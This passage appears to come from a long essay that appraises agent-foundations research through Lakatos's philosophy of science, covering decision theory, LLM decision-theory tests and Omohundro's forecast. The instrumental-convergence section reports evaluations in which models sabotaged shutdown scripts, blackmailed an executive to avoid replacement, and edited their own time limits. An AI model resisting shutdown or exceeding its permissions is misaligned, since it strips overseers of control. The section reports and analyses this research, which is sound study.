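Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate without a predictor. Critch describes the simplest attempt, a program called IsMeBot that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two IsMeBots cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. But if one player adds a comment to the code, which does not change how the program runs, the programs no longer match and both defect.

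Mihály Bárász and colleagues, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which began at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, replaced the comparison of code with a search for proofs. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots might seem likely to wait for each other forever. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out why they don't. Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot":

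1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. Then each FairBot finds it and cooperates, so P is true.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the proof system can establish this by reading the code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves P, and both programs cooperate.

Here the theorem that makes Emmy take the five dollars produces the better outcome. FairBot is also safe from exploitation if its proof system proves only truths, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will too. But it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, when it could defect and get more. PrudentBot, from the same paper, avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

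Bárász and colleagues repaired the assumption that players can't see how their opponents decide. Unlike Dai's proposal, their result doesn't change the arrow. A causal agent choosing which program to submit has an ordinary reason to submit FairBot, because the opponent will read the code and respond to it.

### Supposing the impossible

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their theory has a large gap. What a function outputs on a given input is a mathematical fact. Asking what would happen if it gave a different output means supposing something impossible, like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, and nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions.

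The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he explains why the gap may be fatal. Mathematicians suppose impossible things in proofs by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. If the agent's function in fact outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "two boxes" would imply both that B is empty and that B holds a million. If the agent makes this supposition while remaining certain about arithmetic, its beliefs no longer obey the laws of probability. It is also unclear whether the agent should hold fixed its function's outputs in other problems. Schwarz wonders why the agent couldn't instead suppose something possible, such as being the kind of agent who takes one box.

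Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either that claim or its opposite is probably impossible. They add that people can tell when someone is predicting them and work out what this implies, so workable methods exist. These comparisons help only partly, because nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is false, while an agent may know what its own function outputs. Logical induction did not solve the problem of reasoning from a known falsehood, so functional decision theory depends on a repair that the field has not made.

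In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) doubts that the theory has definite implications even in its central cases. He imagines a predictor who relies on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She doesn't run anything like the agent's algorithm, so an agent following the theory should treat her as it treats the lesion and take both boxes. Most realistic predictors are like her. Demski suggested accepting this result, but MacAskill thinks it removes much of the motive for the theory, since the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

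There may also be no fact about which algorithm a system is running. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and leaves it out whenever ours shows it. If the sign means "negative" abroad too, the two machines compute different functions, but if it means "positive" there, they compute the same one. The machines' internal workings don't determine what the sign means, so they don't determine whether the machines run the same algorithm. By the same reasoning, there is no fact about whether a predictor shares the agent's algorithm.

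### Known losses

The best-known objection to functional decision theory is MacAskill's bomb case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box. She left a note explaining this. No other agent exists, and nobody will predict this one again. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes the left box and dies. MacAskill holds that an agent that is certain what each option will bring should take the best one, and that any plausible theory must respect this rule.

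Defenders reply that we should judge an agent by how it fares across everything that could have happened. An agent disposed to go left would meet a bomb once in 10²⁴ cases and would otherwise save $100. Going left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing about $10²⁶. The arithmetic is right, but an agent who already sees the bomb will still burn to death if it goes left.

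Schwarz makes the same objection with a blackmail case. Someone threatens to reveal a ruinous secret unless the agent pays $1. An agent that follows functional decision theory refuses, because agents known to refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz calls this insane, since the threat has already arrived, though he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. In another case, an agent knows that having children would make its life miserable, and believes that its father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. The agent reasons that if the theory's output were "no children", it would probably not exist, so it has children and is miserable.

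Yudkowsky and Soares argue for functional decision theory largely on the grounds that agents who follow it end up with more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on the comparison. An agent already facing the blackmailer does better by paying, and someone could always set out to punish agents for following the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that punishment unfair because it depends on how an agent decides, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent does. That reply doesn't answer the bomb and blackmail cases, where the two sides are evaluating different things. MacAskill distinguishes evaluating an act from evaluating a procedure for choosing acts, and the best procedure can sometimes produce a bad act.

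Agent foundations is about agents that people will design, so there is a good case that the decision procedure is what matters. But Schwarz argues that the designer could instead change what the agent cares about. An agent that follows causal decision theory will cooperate with its twin if it cares about the twin's payoff, and will refuse a blackmailer if it has enough pride. Such an agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but Schwarz thinks that situation almost never arises. His argument is stronger for people than for programs, which others can copy and simulate.

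### What language models choose

In December 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a test of how language models handle problems like Newcomb's. Epoch AI describes the current version, DTBench, as 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have correct answers, and guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 are about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it favours taking one box. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the 407 questions right, so they are now of little use for comparing the best models.

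According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026), the 2024 study found that models were more likely to take one box if they were better at decision theory or more capable in general. Anthropic found a similar link between capability and evidential attitudes when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. The 2026 post also reports an informal test in which the major models took one box and smoked, as functional decision theory recommends. Developers now treat such attitudes as relevant to safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a decision theory evaluation alongside those for honesty and reckless behaviour.

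Kundu and colleagues tested models' choices instead of their opinions. They had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then fell to zero as similarity rose further.

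In their written reasoning, the models appealed mainly to their own payoff and seldom to the common good. Kundu and colleagues capture much of this reasoning with a single number b, the probability that the other player will switch strategy if the agent does. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 1, lone defection 3 and lone cooperation 0. If both players are cooperating, an agent that switches to defecting expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3, which is at most 2 when b is at least ½. Setting b to 0 gives standard game theory, and setting it to 1 makes the agent reason as if it were playing an exact copy of itself.

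This is weak evidence that capable agents converge on any particular theory. Models were trained on many arguments about Newcomb's problem, many of them from people who favour one-boxing, and may be repeating them. Some of the cooperation also looks accidental. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise.

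### Belt or core?

Yudkowsky and Soares call the causal, evidential and functional theories all "expected utility theories". The three share the same utilities, outcomes and sum, and differ only in the arrow. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the philosopher James Joyce, who holds that decision theories disagree about "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated" and not about value. On this view, the readings of the arrow are rival hypotheses in the protective belt, and researchers have replaced one with another several times without anybody leaving the field.

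However, the replacements change what the formula means. A causal agent assigns expected utility to an act it could perform now. A functional agent facing a blackmailer evaluates refusal mostly by imagining worlds in which the threat is never made and there is nothing to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares hoped to adapt Joyce's theorem, which derives expected utility from simpler conditions on preference. The theorem assumes that when we suppose an agent does something, the agent does it in the supposed situation, and Schwarz observes that functional evaluation breaks this assumption. Dai stopped updating on evidence and described maximizing expected utility under mathematical uncertainty as a temporary placeholder. If expected utility were the hard core, these changes would revise it.

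But expected utility has already failed the tests for a hard core. If the core is the belief that agency has simple general laws, all these decision theories belong in the protective belt. Each proposes one rule for every case, and its counterexamples count against that rule but don't suggest that no rule exists. Only MacAskill's calculator example threatens the core. If the algorithm a physical system runs depends on interpretation, laws about decision algorithms may have no definite subject. Researchers could still fall back on evidential decision theory, which needs only correlations.

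The sharper version of the core is that an agent able to compare whole plans won't choose one that is worse by all its own standards. The work on decision theory also shows that this principle is ambiguous, because it doesn't specify when the agent compares the plans. The causal agent breaks it by refusing to pay the $100 if the comparison comes before the coin lands, and the updateless agent breaks it by paying if the comparison comes afterwards.

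## Where did the positive heuristic come from?

Researchers in agent foundations took up the five-and-ten problem and the Löbian obstacle when nobody had seen a machine choose the smaller bill or hesitate to build a successor. In Lakatos's scheme, the positive heuristic guides this choice of problems, and he thought a strong one lets scientists work for years with little regard for counterevidence.

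### Newton's sequence of models

Lakatos, in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, described a series of models through which Newton worked out his theory of the planets:

1. One planet circles a fixed sun, and both are points. In this model Newton derived the inverse-square law for Kepler's ellipses.
2. The sun and the planet both circle their common centre of gravity.
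3. Several planets circle the sun, which attracts them, but they don't attract one another.
4. The sun and the planets are solid balls.
5. The balls spin and wobble.
6. The planets attract one another and so disturb one another's orbits.
7. The planets bulge instead of being perfectly round.

Newton let the sun move in his model because his own third law required it, and he replaced points with balls because a point with mass would be infinitely dense, which nobody could accept. No observation prompted either change. The first is small, since the sun has about 1,047 times the mass of Jupiter and the point that both circle lies just above the sun's surface. Lakatos wrote that a scientist with such a plan can "lie down on his couch, shut his eyes and forget about the data". On his account, Newton looked anxiously at the facts only when he reached the sixth model, which explained many of them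 and failed on many others.

Lakatos used "model" to mean a set of assumptions that scientists know they will have to replace, and roughly how. This is a stricter requirement than being a simplification, and it gives agent foundations a standard to meet.

Lakatos embellished the story, as he did with Halley's comet, by writing that the mathematics of solid balls delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade. But Newton told Halley in 1686 that he had found the key proof only the year before, and historians now date most of the sequence to 1684 and 1685. Still, the theoretical reasons for the changes are real.

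### Four working rules

Nobody in agent foundations has published an official list of rules, but four recur where its researchers explain their choices:

1. Solve the problem for unlimited computing power first.
2. Find the idealization that makes the solution fail, and remove it.
3. Look for a paradox, because a paradox marks a confusion.
4. Ask what an agent that can rewrite itself would preserve.

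Yudkowsky calls the first rule unbounded analysis. Soares defended it at length in a July 2015 post for MIRI. He and his colleagues found their problems by asking what they still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler.

Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. On an unlimited computer, a version of AIXI would learn to answer well. So we know how to solve computer vision in principle, and engineers have to make the solution run on real computers. The box must be indestructible because AIXI would otherwise tamper with the scoring, just as it would seize its programmers' reward button.

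Nobody knows how to write a program that would use factories and laboratories to fill the universe with diamond, however fast the computer it ran on, even one the size of Jupiter. The picture-answering program can run each hypothesis and score it but cannot look inside it. A diamond-maker has to look inside its model of the world to find the carbon atoms, and it must keep finding them after it learns that atoms consist of smaller particles. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem ontology identification. MIRI chose to work on problems like the diamond-maker's and left problems like the box to everyone else.

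The second rule guards against cheating at the first. In *Unbounded analysis*, Yudkowsky describes two ways to cheat. One is to assume away the puzzle, for example by letting a parent agent simulate everything its successor will do, which rules out a more capable successor. The remedy is to turn the objection into a new requirement, here that the solution work without the parent knowing its successor's exact actions, and try again. The other way to cheat is to represent the puzzle with a symbol without saying how to calculate it. For example, someone could add to AIXI's formula a term for the effects of dropping an anvil on its computer, but the puzzle remains unless they explain how to calculate that term. In both cases, Yudkowsky treats a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign.

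The third rule, to find "the next tractable-looking problem that confuses you", comes from a character in "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a dialogue by Yudkowsky that MIRI published in 2018. The case of the agent that puts off pressing its button forever is a good problem by this standard, because harmless-looking assumptions lead to an absurd result, so at least one of them must be wrong. The fourth rule led to the work on tiling agents. It also gave Yudkowsky and Soares a reason to reject causal decision theory, since agents that follow it would rewrite themselves to use a different theory.

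Lakatos thought one could often sum up a positive heuristic in a loose picture. Newton's was that planets are "gravitating spinning-tops of roughly spherical shape". Newtonians never held to it as rigidly as to the law of gravitation. A comparable picture for agent foundations might be that a real agent is an AIXI small enough to fit inside its own world.

### From AIXI to Emmy

The field's main models can stand beside Newton's:

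| Model | Idealization it removes | What it still assumes or lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI (2000) | The agent knows how likely each outcome is | Unlimited computing power, no equals, a barrier between agent and world |
| Agents with reflective oracles (2015) | No other agent is as powerful | Unlimited computing power, knowledge of every logical consequence |
| Logical inductors (2016) | The reasoner knows every logical consequence | No account of action |
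| Embedded agents (2018) | A barrier separates agent and world | No complete model yet |

MIRI planned its research in a similar way to Newton. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) came with a supporting paper on each of six problems, including logical uncertainty and realistic models of the world. Reflective oracles followed within a year and logical induction within two. Theoretical difficulties prompted every change, just as they led Newton to replace the fixed sun in his model with a moving one.

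But each of Newton's early models contains the one before it as a special case. If the planet's mass in the second model is zero, the sun stands still, as in the first model. The models in the table instead branch out from AIXI in different directions. Logical inductors, for example, do not extend the agents with reflective oracles.

Newton also knew what would replace each assumption. Soares and Fallenstein knew in 2014 that the barrier around AIXI had to be removed, but they could only ask which environments contain a given algorithm and how an agent should weigh them. AIXI meets only half of Lakatos's definition of a model, since its users know that they must replace it but don't know how.

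The largest difference is in the starting point. Newton could ignore the data for a while because he started from a model that had to yield Kepler's ellipses, which Kepler had derived from years of Tycho Brahe's observations. AIXI did not have to match any comparable regularity about agents, unless one counts the assumption, taken from Solomonoff, that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence is usually right. *Lakatos on Newton*, a blog post on the same passage, describes Newton's models as a series of increasingly hard thought experiments, which fits agent foundations better than it fits Newton.

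### Five possible sources

A source for these rules has to explain why researchers chose these problems over others, and it has to be old enough.

The hard core explains only part of the positive heuristic. Lakatos thought Descartes's followers learned from his clockwork universe what kind of explanation to look for, and the belief that agency has simple general laws does lead to some of the field's questions, such as Altair's about what counts as optimization. But someone who held that belief could just as well have begun by measuring bacteria, markets or brains, so it doesn't explain why anyone would turn to Löb's theorem or imagine a computer the size of Jupiter.

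The imaginary computer comes from computer science. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, and argued correctly that it concealed a person. He also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon showed how a machine could play perfectly. It would follow every legal continuation to the end of the game, mark the final positions as won, drawn or lost, and work backwards, counting a position as won if some move leads to one that is lost for the opponent. The tree of continuations is finite, because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. But it is far too large to search, with about 10^120 games by Shannon's estimate, and the computer Deep Blue did not beat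 the world champion until 1997. Yudkowsky's point is that Shannon understood what kind of work chess requires, while Poe was confused about it.

If this was the source, researchers should have passed over vision and language, which they could solve by brute force, and chosen problems like the diamond-maker, and they did. The dates fit too, since Hutter published AIXI in 2000 and the 2014 agenda already tells the story of Poe and Shannon. However, Shannon's paper also described a practical method, in which a real machine would look only some moves ahead and judge the positions it reached, for instance by counting pieces. Agent foundations adopted his approach of first solving a problem with unlimited computing power, but most of its unlimited solutions have had no practical counterpart.

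Mathematical logic and analytic decision theory supplied much of the material. Löb's theorem, Gaifman's probabilities for mathematical sentences and Newcomb's problem were decades old when the field began. The researcher in "The Rocket Alignment Problem" also appeals to existing work when she explains that she studies cannonballs in order to reach the moon because mathematicians have already worked out a great deal about aiming cannons. A logician or decision theorist interested in AI would naturally have studied proof-based cooperation and predictors, but would have had no special reason to study ontology identification or how to make a machine accept correction, both of which are in the 2014 agenda. These older fields therefore explain the form of the problems better than why they were chosen.

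The oldest source within the field is a scenario in which a program improves its own code. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI's predecessor, the Singularity Institute, to build such a program, and in 2001 he wrote at length about how it could keep its goals as it changed. Around 2013 the institute still planned to build one itself with a small team. Someone who expects this will worry about whether a program can trust its successor and whether its way of making decisions will survive rewriting. An error in the first version might pass to every later one, which is a reason to want something close to proof. The scenario also explains why Soares assumed in 2015 that the first smarter-than-human AI would be new software, not a copy of a brain, and that any reliable one would need components that people had designed from the ground up.

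The scenario does not explain why researchers began by studying unlimited computers, because the same worries first led to engineering. One of the institute's first projects was Flare, a programming language for writing the AI, and the mathematics came later.

The analogy with physics came last. In the dialogue, Beth works for the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, in a world where nobody understands orbits. She is trying to find the speed at which a cannonball would circle a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso asks what this has to do with the moon, since nobody proposes to get there by cannon. Beth replies that anyone who could land a rocket on the moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

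In our world the answer is about 7.9 kilometres a second. At that speed the ball falls about 5 metres in the first second, and the ground curves away by the same amount over the 7.9 kilometres the ball travels. Real satellites a few hundred kilometres up travel at about 7.7 kilometres a second, so the ideal case closely approximates the real one.

The dialogue maps closely onto MIRI's work. Beth's "tiling positions" are the tiling agents, and her "logical undiscreteness", which is calculus under another name, stands for logical uncertainty. But those problems came before the rocket comparison. Yudkowsky also used the comparison in *Unbounded analysis*, and by then the tiling problem had been in writing for about nine years. The analogy justifies a heuristic that researchers were already using. It also works better as an illustration than as evidence, because readers know that the same laws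 govern cannonballs and rockets, but nobody knows whether what holds for AIXI holds for a trained network.

Most plausibly, then, the researchers took their questions from the scenario of a self-improving program, the order in which to attack them from computer science, and their tools from logic and decision theory. By Lakatos's standards this is mostly internal history, because the researchers saw the scenario as part of the problem. It also means that their choice of problems depends on a forecast about how people will build AI.

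### Deep learning

That forecast was wrong about the method. Engineers built systems that converse, write software and prove theorems by training large neural networks, without solving any of the field's problems. Lakatos allows scientists to ignore anomalies, but it isn't obvious that deep learning's success was one. It contradicted no theorem about ideal agents, and in 2015 Soares had described deep learning as a powerful way to solve problems that researchers already knew how to solve by brute force. On that view, the diamond-maker problem remained unsolved.

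It did more to weaken one argument for the first rule. Yudkowsky writes that if we can't solve a problem with infinite computing power, we definitely can't solve it with a limited amount. This is true of programs, since any program that runs on a real computer would also run on an unlimited one. But people who search for a program instead of writing it, as they do when they train a network, can obtain it without understanding the unlimited solution.

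Soares knew that searches can do this, and it worried him. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used artificial evolution to design a circuit that would produce a regular signal. One resulting circuit did not use the capacitors that human designers rely on. It turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Bird and Layzell could not have foreseen this from a simulation that left out radio waves. So the rule is still good advice for anyone who needs to know what a system will do, though it was a poor guide to which systems would appear first.

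Another argument, from *Unbounded analysis*, is now dated. The page defends work on paper partly on the grounds that current AI algorithms are a bad fit for demonstrating how advanced agents might go wrong. According to a note now on the page, "current" refers to a decade ago, and nobody can still make the claim with confidence. A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a forum post about the 2014 agenda, doubted from the start that a theory of safety could come before the capabilities. In the commenter's experience, even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

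MIRI responded with a second agenda, by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Critch. It announced the agenda in July 2016, in *New paper* (2016), and promised it about half of the researchers' time. The agenda was meant for a future in which advanced AI arrives fairly soon and develops from existing machine learning. Two of its eight research areas differ over what a cooking robot should do when the fridge is nearly empty, the cat walks past, and nothing in the robot's training settled whether cats are food. One approach has the robot notice the ambiguity and ask, while the other has it assume that anything so unlike its examples of food isn't food.

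These questions concern what a learning system should do with cases its data don't cover, and they can be posed without assuming unlimited computing power. In MIRI's comparison of the agendas, seven of the eight areas fall under tolerance for human error. The eighth, goals about the world itself instead of the machine's sensory data, corresponds to the earlier work on world-models. None corresponds to decision theory, logical uncertainty or Vingean reflection. The filters also changed. Soares had looked for problems that ordinary AI research would not solve, but Taylor et al. (2016) note that many of their areas were already attracting interest from the wider machine-learning community.

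Some of the old heuristic remained in the agenda. One area, mild optimization, concerns how a system could pursue a goal without trying too hard, which is a puzzle on any computer. But the agenda starts from the systems that engineers have, so it is better described as a second heuristic, which MIRI adopted in case a different forecast proved right. MIRI did little with the agenda after Taylor left in 2017. The mostly unpublished research that began that year was partly a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, so that people could understand the resulting system from the start. In that project MIRI kept the old assumption about how to build a safe machine and tried to do without deep learning.

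Agent foundations may have asked good questions that people who study trained networks will answer. Lakatos describes a similar case. In 1815 William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's was measured at about 35.5, and his followers blamed impure samples. They spent decades improving their methods of purification, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas gave up and declared the idea baseless. The samples were in fact chemically pure, but natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom that behave alike in chemical reactions and can be separated only by physical methods. Lakatos thought Prout's followers had been right to persist, though they used the wrong tools. The answer came from Ernest Rutherford's school of physicists, who were working on something else.

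### Does convenience choose the problems?

A heuristic that ignores data needs some other basis for judging which problems matter, and critics suspect that this one favours whatever makes tractable mathematics. The field's own texts give them some support. Tractability comes first among the 2014 agenda's criteria. Of three challenges, the agenda gives most attention to designing an agent that reliably pursues some goal, because that challenge offered "the largest number of currently tractable research questions". Yet in 2016 MIRI described the same agenda as starting with the problems that people understood least. Those two policies conflict, because there is rarely usable mathematics for a problem that nobody understands. Logic and decision theory already provided tools for studying self-trust and prediction, and the best-known theorems concern those topics. Ontology identification had few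 such tools, and MIRI proved nothing about it comparable to logical induction.

A researcher at AIXI Labs also raises this worry from inside the field. *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* compares much of the mathematics to scrying, the practice of staring into a glass to learn about something else, where the danger is that the glass becomes more interesting than what it was supposed to show. The researcher thinks academic learning theory stalled because people pursued useful simplified models for their own sake, and that agent foundations is highly prone to the same fault. At a recent Iliad conference, Yudkowsky asked whether anyone's plan for aligning AI was really waiting for the solution to a mathematical problem. According to the post, nobody there has an account of how even a machine that could prove anything would lead to safe superintelligence.

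One defence is that tractability was only a filter. Soares first asked what would remain unsolved in a simpler world, then discarded problems that were intractable, that others would solve anyway, or that people could safely leave to machines. The last two conditions exclude a lot of attractive mathematics. Precision also has a use that doesn't depend on the theorems. Because Hutter had specified AIXI completely, nobody could answer "Oh, I didn't mean that" when critics pointed out that it would try to seize its own reward channel, whereas people defending a vague proposal could have kept giving that answer indefinitely.

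A commenter on the scrying post adds that mathematicians often state a famous problem as a bet that solving it will require a better theory of the whole area. Lakatos had a similar view of proofs. The teacher in his dialogue about polyhedra, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, defends a proof that fails to prove its conclusion: "Columbus did not reach India but he discovered something quite interesting." The Löbian obstacle is a fair example. Researchers posed it in logic because the tools were there, and working on it led them beyond logic. Yudkowsky conceded that the obstacle might be an artefact of using formal logic, and he challenged anyone who thought so to show how probabilistic reasoning would remove it. Logical induction later met part of that challenge.

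But the defence provides no way to recognize a bad bet. In a published conversation with Elizabeth, another LessWrong writer, Alex Altair says he expects success to resemble the reception of Turing's definition of computation, when mathematicians read the definition and agreed that it captured what they had meant. Elizabeth asks whether agent foundations is already reducing anyone's confusion, and he answers, "Oh, no." He also grants that people can feel less confused while their beliefs make no sense. Turing's readers had a further check, because other mathematicians' definitions turned out to be equivalent to his or narrower. Agent foundations does not yet have a comparable check for definitions of "agent".

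AI systems that write proofs may soon make it possible to test whether the heuristic selects problems mainly because mathematicians can solve them. If it does, easier proofs should lead to many more theorems but little more understanding of agents. The AIXI Labs researcher doubts that yes-or-no verdicts on every open conjecture would help much, because ideas for the next conjectures come from the proofs. Full proofs would be more useful, though the researcher suspects that the lab's members would learn less by reading them than they have by writing their own. The researcher most wants a tool that would write a good textbook on any mathematical topic on request.

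## Is the programme progressing or degenerating?

Lakatos judged a science by the novel facts it predicted. Philosophy and mathematics don't predict observations, so in those fields he asked whether researchers were still working on the problem they started with. Both standards apply to agent foundations, because its researchers prove theorems about agents and also forecast how machines will behave.

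### Omohundro's forecast

Omohundro made the field's best-known forecast in 2008. He argued that a robot whose only goal was to win at chess would, unless its makers took special care, resist shutdown, break into other machines and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do so because it can't win games while switched off and more computers would help it win. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, because agents with different ends converge on the same means.

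In 2021 Alexander Turner, Shah, Critch and two colleagues proved a version of it. Suppose a robot can accept shutdown, which is one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If it is equally likely to value any of the four most, refusing shutdown is the better choice in three cases out of four. Their theorem covers a broad class of environments in which some choices keep more options open than others.

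Researchers could not test the forecast on real machines until language models began to work as agents. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave several models easy mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 runs out of 100, and it still sabotaged the script in 7 out of 100 when the prompt also asked it to allow the shutdown. The same year, Anthropic placed 16 models in a fictional company, where each learned from the staff's email that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. There is less evidence about whether models seek resources, but in 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI reported that its automated researcher had tried to extend its time limit by editing the code that enforced it.

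Omohundro's forecast came long before the evidence, and it succeeded against the opposite prediction by some prominent researchers. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued in *Scientific American* that machines would have no survival instinct because they had never needed to evolve one.

Omohundro's prediction did not depend on expected utility, however. It needs only an agent that chooses means to its ends, and Thomas Hobbes described people's restless pursuit of power in similar terms in 1651. Shah, who denies that coherence implies goals, helped prove the 2021 theorem. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended it to many decision procedures that maximize nothing, provided someone could redirect them from one goal to another. The prediction's success therefore does little to support the ideal agent over the alternatives.

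A newer rival explanation is that a language model could resist shutdown by imitation, without reasoning about its goals. Language models learn from human writing, in which nearly everybody wants to stay alive and fictional computers fight people who try to switch them off. The two explanations differ over when resistance should occur. On Omohundro's account, a model has a reason to resist only if shutdown would keep it from achieving one of its goals.

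The evidence on this point is mixed. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated Palisade's experiment but told the models that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the sabotage stopped. That fits Omohundro's account, since a model that wants to follow its instructions then loses nothing by shutting down, but it fits equally well with a model that had misjudged which instruction mattered more. Palisade later found that some models, including Grok 4, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism even when instructed not to. In one variant of Anthropic's experiment, the models learned that their replacement would pursue the same goal, and some of them blackmailed the executive anyway. Imitation explains that blackmail better than Omohundro's reasoning, which gives the models no motive for it.

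Thornley's work on preferential gaps led to a prediction that rivals are much less likely to make. An agent with no preference between a short run and a long one should not give anything up to avoid shutdown, and it can still pursue its goal well within a run of either length. In 2024 he and his colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in grid worlds where pressing a button delayed shutdown. An agent's reward shrank each time it repeated a run of the same length. The agents learned to choose short and long runs about equally often, and to collect coins efficiently in both. The result is small, and the reward was designed to produce it, but the design came from a dispute over the axiom of Completeness, and nobody would have arrived at it by assuming that capable agents have complete preferences.

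### Must a capable agent model its world?

Researchers at Google DeepMind have given two partial answers to Altair's question of whether a system that succeeds in many different worlds must build a model of the one it is in. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt considered an agent that must keep doing well after someone changes how the variables affecting its reward behave, as when a farmer has to choose crops after a dam has altered how rainfall affects the river. They proved that if the agent's losses stay small under a large enough set of such changes, its choices determine an approximate causal model of its environment, which becomes exact as the losses vanish. The proof assumes that no single decision is best in all circumstances and that the agent's decision does not influence the other variables its reward depends on. The second assumption excludes most of what an AI agent does,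 since an agent that edits a file changes the situation it must deal with next.

In 2025 Richens, Everitt and two colleagues dropped that assumption and studied agents that pursue goals with many steps. Their proof gives a procedure for extracting a model from an agent's choices. Suppose pressing a lever turns a light green with some unknown probability. The experimenter offers the agent two goals for the next 100 presses, one in which the light turns green at most r times and one in which it turns green more than r times, and makes the agent's first move commit it to one of them. A perfect agent picks the likelier goal. If the true probability is 70%, it prefers "more than r" for every r below 70 and "at most r" from 70 upwards, so the experimenter can infer the probability to within about one percentage point from where the agent switches. The estimate is less precise for an imperfect agent,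 but the error shrinks as the goals get longer and the agent fails less often. If an agent is competent only at one-step goals, its choices reveal nothing about the probability, and it need not have a model.

These theorems apply to any agent that meets their conditions, whatever it is made of, so they are the kind of law that should exist if the simple-laws belief is true. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposing view in 1991, arguing that intelligent behaviour does not need internal models because the world can serve as its own model. Much of reinforcement learning has since worked without explicit models.

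The 2025 theorem assumes a lot, though. Its environment has finitely many states and rules that never change, and the agent can observe it fully. The agent also does nearly as well as possible on every goal up to a given length. Such an agent resembles Alexei, with the world in front of him on a screen. The theorem also uses "model" in a weak sense. It shows that an observer can recover the probabilities from the agent's choices, but not that any part of the agent represents them. An impossibly large table listing the right move for every goal and every history would also satisfy the theorem.

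It is also debatable whether agent foundations can take credit for the result. The question is older than the field. In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but their theorem was much weaker than its title, and Wentworth published a repaired version in 2021. Everitt wrote his doctorate under Hutter, and Ngo counts the theory of agents based on causal graphs as agent foundations. But neither proof uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, Löb's theorem or logical induction, and a researcher who had never heard of MIRI could have written both. Like Prout's followers, the field can take some credit for persisting with the right question, but people close to it found an answer with other tools.

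### What Lakatos held against Carnap

Most of the field's own results are theorems that forecast nothing, and for these the standard is the one Lakatos applied to Carnap in a 1968 essay, reprinted in *Changes in the problem of inductive logic* (1978). Carnap had set out to measure how strongly evidence supports a scientific theory. By 1950 he had a definite rule. Suppose every raven is either black or white, and b of the n ravens seen so far are black. The rule gives the next raven a probability of (b + 1) / (n + 2) of being black, so after ten black ravens out of ten the probability is 11/12. The probability that the next m ravens are all black is then

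11/12 × 12/13 × … × (10 + m)/(11 + m) = 11/(11 + m)

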